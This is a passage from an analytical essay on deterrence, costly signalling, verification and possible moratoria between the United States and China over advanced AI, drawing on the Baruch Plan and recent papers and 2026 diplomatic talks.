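Opinion may well change, but people accepted MAD after nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities and both superpowers had built large arsenals. Supporters of MAIM need governments to accept attacks on civilian companies over a technology that nobody has yet built. A government that tried to justify such an attack would face much the same doubts as one that bombs a reactor before its rival has a nuclear weapon.

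Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack. A company that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, whoever causes the failure. But they also want small attacks to signal displeasure and a readiness to go further, which works only if the victim knows who attacked and what it should stop doing. An anonymous attack might look like an accident or lead the victim to blame another country. A state that privately admits its role can make its demand clear, but it loses most of the protection of secrecy.

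Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will act, and if it acts, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He multiplies these to get a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months.

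Delaney's 25 per cent seems too low by his own definitions. He counts the second claim as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so the first two claims already give a 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent chance of such a delay. The 25 per cent is closer to the chance that China attacks and the United States then gives in. Neither figure measures successful deterrence very well, because a threat that worked perfectly would make attacks unnecessary. Delaney recognises that the American government might not race at all if it expected to back down.

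### Official policy and the case for resilience

According to Mazarr, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in these terms. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage.

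American policy documents sound more like part of a race than part of a deterrence agreement. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion article, quotes an executive order of November 2025 that compared an American AI programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The programme is for scientific research, so the comparison is weak evidence of a bid for dominance, but a nervous rival might still see it as one.

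In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, discussed sabotage, cyberattacks and bombing as possible American responses if China reached AGI first. TechRadar put the bombing in its headline, but Stokes called it the most dangerous option. His list shows that people close to government have thought about such attacks, but not that the US government plans them or would accept similar attacks on American companies.

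If Mazarr is right about the two governments, the claim that MAIM merely organises an existing danger is harder to defend. Suppose governments would have a 10 per cent chance of going to war over AI without MAIM, and its inspections and agreed limits would cut this to 5 per cent. MAIM would then be an improvement. But if the chance is now only 1 per cent because few officials have considered such a war, persuading them to prepare for one could raise it to 5 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that officials will eventually see the danger and should have rules ready when they do.

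Some of MAIM's critics at RAND now favour making AI projects harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes this, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr also wants to disperse, protect and duplicate AI infrastructure, and to combine this with promises of restraint. Both proposals conflict with MAIM, whose supporters want each side's projects to remain vulnerable.

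The nuclear precedent only partly fits their proposals. Missiles that can survive an attack reassure their owner and need not frighten a rival whose own missiles can survive too, but a data centre that can survive an attack may still be used to train the AI that the rival fears. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single project will give its owner absolute dominance. If he is wrong, well-protected data centres could leave a frightened rival with no way to stop a project except a much larger attack.

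## Promises and agreements that could remove the motive to strike

A state would have little reason to attack a rival's AI projects if it could trust the rival not to abuse what they produced. But the rival has to make its promise of restraint believable before it has the power to break that promise. The United States faced a version of this commitment problem in 1946, when it offered to give up the atomic bomb.

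### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of advisers led by David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. The advisers, who included Oppenheimer, doubted that inspection alone would work, because inspectors would have to judge what each national plant was really for. If the authority alone could run such plants, finding a national one would prove a violation.

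Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. His version added punishments for violators and barred members of the Security Council from vetoing them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal that reversed the order of the steps.

| | American plan | Soviet counterproposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A world survey of ores, then international control | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
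| American bombs | Given up after the controls were working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishing violators | No veto | Veto kept |

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its mines and laboratories and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. That information would have been useful to anyone choosing targets. The authority would also have had power over part of Soviet industry, and Soviet officials expected it to have a pro-American majority. American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after the United States disarmed. If the United States could have rebuilt its arsenal in one year and the Soviet Union had needed four to build its first bomb, a collapse of the agreement would have given the Americans a new monopoly for three years.

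The Soviet order had the opposite fault, since the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own, which it was. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The United States had exploded two bombs at Bikini in July, during the talks. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the talks petered out over the next two years.

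I doubt that Baruch could have saved his plan by dropping his demand to abolish the veto, because Stalin wanted a bomb and Truman was unwilling to disarm first. Critics often blame that demand, and it did make agreement harder. The small number of bombs was also an obstacle. Three hidden bombs hardly matter if two countries have 1,000 each, but they give one country a monopoly if both are supposed to have none. An agreement to abolish a weapon therefore needs much better verification than an agreement to limit it, and the same would be true of a ban on superintelligence if a single secret project could be decisive.

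### Making a promise expensive to break

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival. One method is costly signalling, in which a state accepts a cost to show its intentions or to change its own later incentives. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost.

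| Signal | When the state pays | Does restraint avoid or recover the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Yes | A public vow that would disgrace whoever broke it |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money spent on making AI obey limits |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | No | A fixed commitment to keep funding that work |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | Assets held by a third country until the state has kept its word |

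Their formal appendix shows why the third column matters. In the model, State A is about to gain a decisive advantage. It may be restrained or aggressive, and State B can't tell which. A sends its signal, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B doesn't, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose war is worth −20 to each state and peace is worth 0. Being dominated is worth −100 to B, while dominating B is worth 50 to an aggressive A and 0 to a restrained one. If A promises not to exploit its advantage and accepts a penalty of 60 for breaking that promise, an aggressive A that breaks it gets 50 − 60 = −10. Keeping the promise gets it 0, so B has no reason to attack. B still can't tell whether A is aggressive or restrained, because both kinds of government would make this promise to avoid a war. B is safe only because the penalty is larger than the gain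 from domination.

A sunk cost of 60 would not restrain an aggressive A, because once it had paid, it would get −10 by exploiting its advantage and −60 by refraining. A smaller sunk cost would not reveal A's intentions. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid a war that costs 20, while an aggressive one would pay up to 70, because avoiding the war also lets it collect 50 later. The aggressive government would therefore pay any amount that the restrained one would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

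The worked example depends on a penalty that outweighs anything A could gain. Patell and Guest call the difficulty of finding such a penalty the power shift problem. If AI made domination worth 500, a penalty of 60 would not deter A. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country profited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to do so. Reducible costs don't depend on anyone's disapproval, but they still have to outweigh the gain. A deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to an economy transformed by AI.

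Patell and Guest call their other obstacle type shift. A restrained government may become aggressive, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. In their model, B tolerates this risk only if its probability is at most 20 per cent, which is the loss from war (20) divided by the loss from being dominated (100). They say that type shift can undermine even the promise that works by tying hands. This doesn't quite follow from their assumptions, because a government that turned aggressive would still face the penalty of 60 for a gain of 50. Type shift matters if the changed government values domination at more than 60, which is plausible, but then B needs a larger penalty as well as evidence of good character.

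#### When B is uncertain

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if a rival is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Making it credible might take both a great deal of policy work and technical breakthroughs. They think this is much more feasible if the rival has realistic doubts about that advantage.

Suppose B puts an 80 per cent chance on a decisive advantage being possible, an 80 per cent chance on A getting it first, and a 50 per cent chance on A then exploiting it. The combined chance is 32 per cent, which is above B's threshold of 20 per cent, so B attacks. Now suppose A makes a public promise that would restrain two fifths of aggressive governments, the ones with the least to gain. The chance of exploitation falls to 30 per cent and the combined chance to about 19 per cent, so B waits. The same promise would fail if B were certain that A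 would get a decisive advantage first, because the combined chance would then be 30 per cent. The promise may also need to last only until B catches up.

But such a promise makes a difference only in a middle range of estimates. If B's first two estimates were 50 and 60 per cent, the combined chance would be 15 per cent and B would wait anyway. If both were 100 per cent, the promise would lower the chance only from 50 to 30 per cent and B would still attack.

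The promise also covers only part of what a rival might fear. Patell and Guest define restraint as not threatening another country's survival, but Fearon's declining state fears having to accept worse bargains. China might believe an American promise not to overthrow its government and still fear what the United States could demand over Taiwan.

### Taking the option away

A state could instead make itself unable to exploit a decisive advantage, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that lacked dangerous abilities, or that refused to help anyone attack another country's sovereignty. Developers can't currently make AI refuse reliably. The state would also have to control what the AI invented, because its army could use a new weapon without the AI's help. It would also have to ensure that the AI didn't help build a successor without the same limits. But if the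 AI passed its limits on to every later generation, badly chosen limits would be hard to correct.

Some of their other ideas would restrict weapons. An "active shield" would be a weapon able to fire only after an attack on its owner. It would have to detect an attack, and both its owner and the enemy would have reasons to feed it false information. A missile that switched itself off over a particular country would be simpler, because it would need only to track its location. Either kind would reassure a rival only if such weapons made up most of the arsenal.

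Patell and Guest also consider moving American AI chips to a country the United States does not control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. No one would have to decide when to return a deposit, although the United States might use its new power to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest acknowledge that these ideas are far outside normal policy.

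Automatic punishment has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If any participant complained that another was not complying, UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. When the European parties used this rule in 2025, the sanctions returned as intended, but this derailed the effort to renew inspections.

Congress could take a more ordinary step, such as requiring a president to consult it before attacking another state, but even this would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might last an hour and involve no soldiers, so it might not meet that definition.

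### Checking that a state keeps its word

To rely on a foreclosure guarantee, a rival would have to verify that the AI systems it knew about were harmless and that there were no others. Patell and Guest think both would be extremely difficult. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests, so a test shows only what the model was like when it was tested. Inspectors who looked closely enough to be certain might also learn how to build a better model, much as a survey of Soviet mines would have helped American bomber crews.

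Ruling out secret projects would require tracking most of a country's advanced chips. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a hidden project in any three-month period. If the project takes two years, they have an 83 per cent chance of finding it before it finishes, but if better algorithms cut the work to one year, their chance falls to 59 per cent. Verification that is adequate when the parties sign an agreement may therefore become inadequate as algorithms improve.

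Verification matters less if deception would do less harm. A government that would suffer badly but survive if its rival cheated can accept imperfect inspections. This is one reason to combine promises with preparations that don't depend on trust.

### Resilience and pledges not to attack

Suppose a leader expects 80 units of harm from a rival's AI project. An attack has an even chance of stopping the project, so it would prevent 40 units on average. It would also cause 25 units through retaliation and the risk of nuclear war, so he attacks. He would hold back if the rival dispersed and protected its data centres enough to cut the chance of success to 20 per cent, because an attack would then prevent only 16 units. He would also hold back if the rival made a promise that halved the harm he expects, because an attack, still with an even chance of success, would then prevent only 20.

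RAND's AGI Rideout strategy mainly uses the first method. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-based weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. A great practical advantage is that the United States could begin without China's agreement or any inspections. But resilience does not reduce the 80 units of harm, and it may increase them, because a rival could see defences against its weapons as preparation for an attack. The defences would also have to be ready before the weapons they were meant to stop.

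Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China each formally commit not to attack the other's AI progress, and that they work together on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would show restraint in using new AI capabilities. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for these promises to solve the problem, and treats the promises as a base for further measures. His strategy still centres on resilience, along with good intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind.

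These pledges would bind the state that fears decline, whereas Patell and Guest want to bind the state that is gaining power. If AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects, a pledge not to attack is easy to keep. It would be most likely to fail if a government suddenly thought it was about to lose everything, because breaking the pledge would then seem less bad than keeping it. His measures also conflict with each other. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If China also hid and dispersed parts of its AI, each country would know less about the other.

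### When a pause would serve both sides

A mutual halt would remove the project that each rival fears. Critics say that no state would keep to one, because each would gain by continuing while the other stopped. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reply that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest if losing control of it would be bad enough. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban.

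In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both, and one that wins after pausing has no chance of causing one. For each state, its own safe victory is worth 1, its rival's is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is a loss of C. Racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning, and raises it more when σ, a measure of uncertainty, is small.

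If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. If the rival races, pausing is still best only when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

For two equally capable states, q is 0.5. The formulas then give these results.

| W | σ | Both race | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause regardless |
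|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each state wants to pause only if it expects the other to, so verification would be valuable. Above the upper threshold, each wants to pause whatever the other does, so a pause doesn't require trust. If a government thought losing control was ten times as bad as winning was good, it would pause in all three rows.

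A large lead changes the result. Suppose W and C are both 1, σ is 0.2, and the leader would win 82 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The rival races, because the leader's caution gives it a better chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. The leader can prevent it only by changing what the rival stands to gain or how much the rival fears a disaster.

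Some of the model's assumptions make a moratorium look more useful than it would be. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it. Raising σ only makes a lead count for less. More importantly, the model's moratorium is a period of perfect safety work after which one state still wins, and if W is 1, the loser gets nothing. Such a pause would remove the danger of an accident but leave the loser with the same reason to attack before the winner finished.

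The model also assumes that both governments see the same danger. With W at 1 and σ at 0.2, a government that put C at 3 would pause, while an equally capable rival that put it at 0.5 would race. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI summit in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. This is weak evidence of what a government would give up, because signing the declaration required little and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

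### What governments and laboratories have done

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI laboratories, for companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could help with verification, but a foreign government would have to trust them, and a company can't promise what its own government will do with its models.

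China and the United States held their first AI dialogue the same month, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). After a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said it would cover ways of testing AI and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

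A warning channel could reduce the kind of fear Schelling studied by stopping one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It would do much less to reduce the fear of a future imbalance, because it includes no promise about how either government would use superior AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The understanding might prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake, but people would presumably make the decision to launch a preventive war even without it. Trump also said that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump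 se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. At the same summit he called the technology "almost completely good", which suggests that he would put C rather low.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China would have little reason to take this as a sign of restraint. Patell and Guest would call most of the leaders' assurances cheap talk, but they think regular meetings can still help by building channels for stronger agreements and giving each side fresh evidence of the other's intentions.

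The AI exchange due by November was separate from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. On 21 November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from 聯合新聞網, part of Taiwan's United Daily News group, said both governments had confirmed the next round for 27 November.
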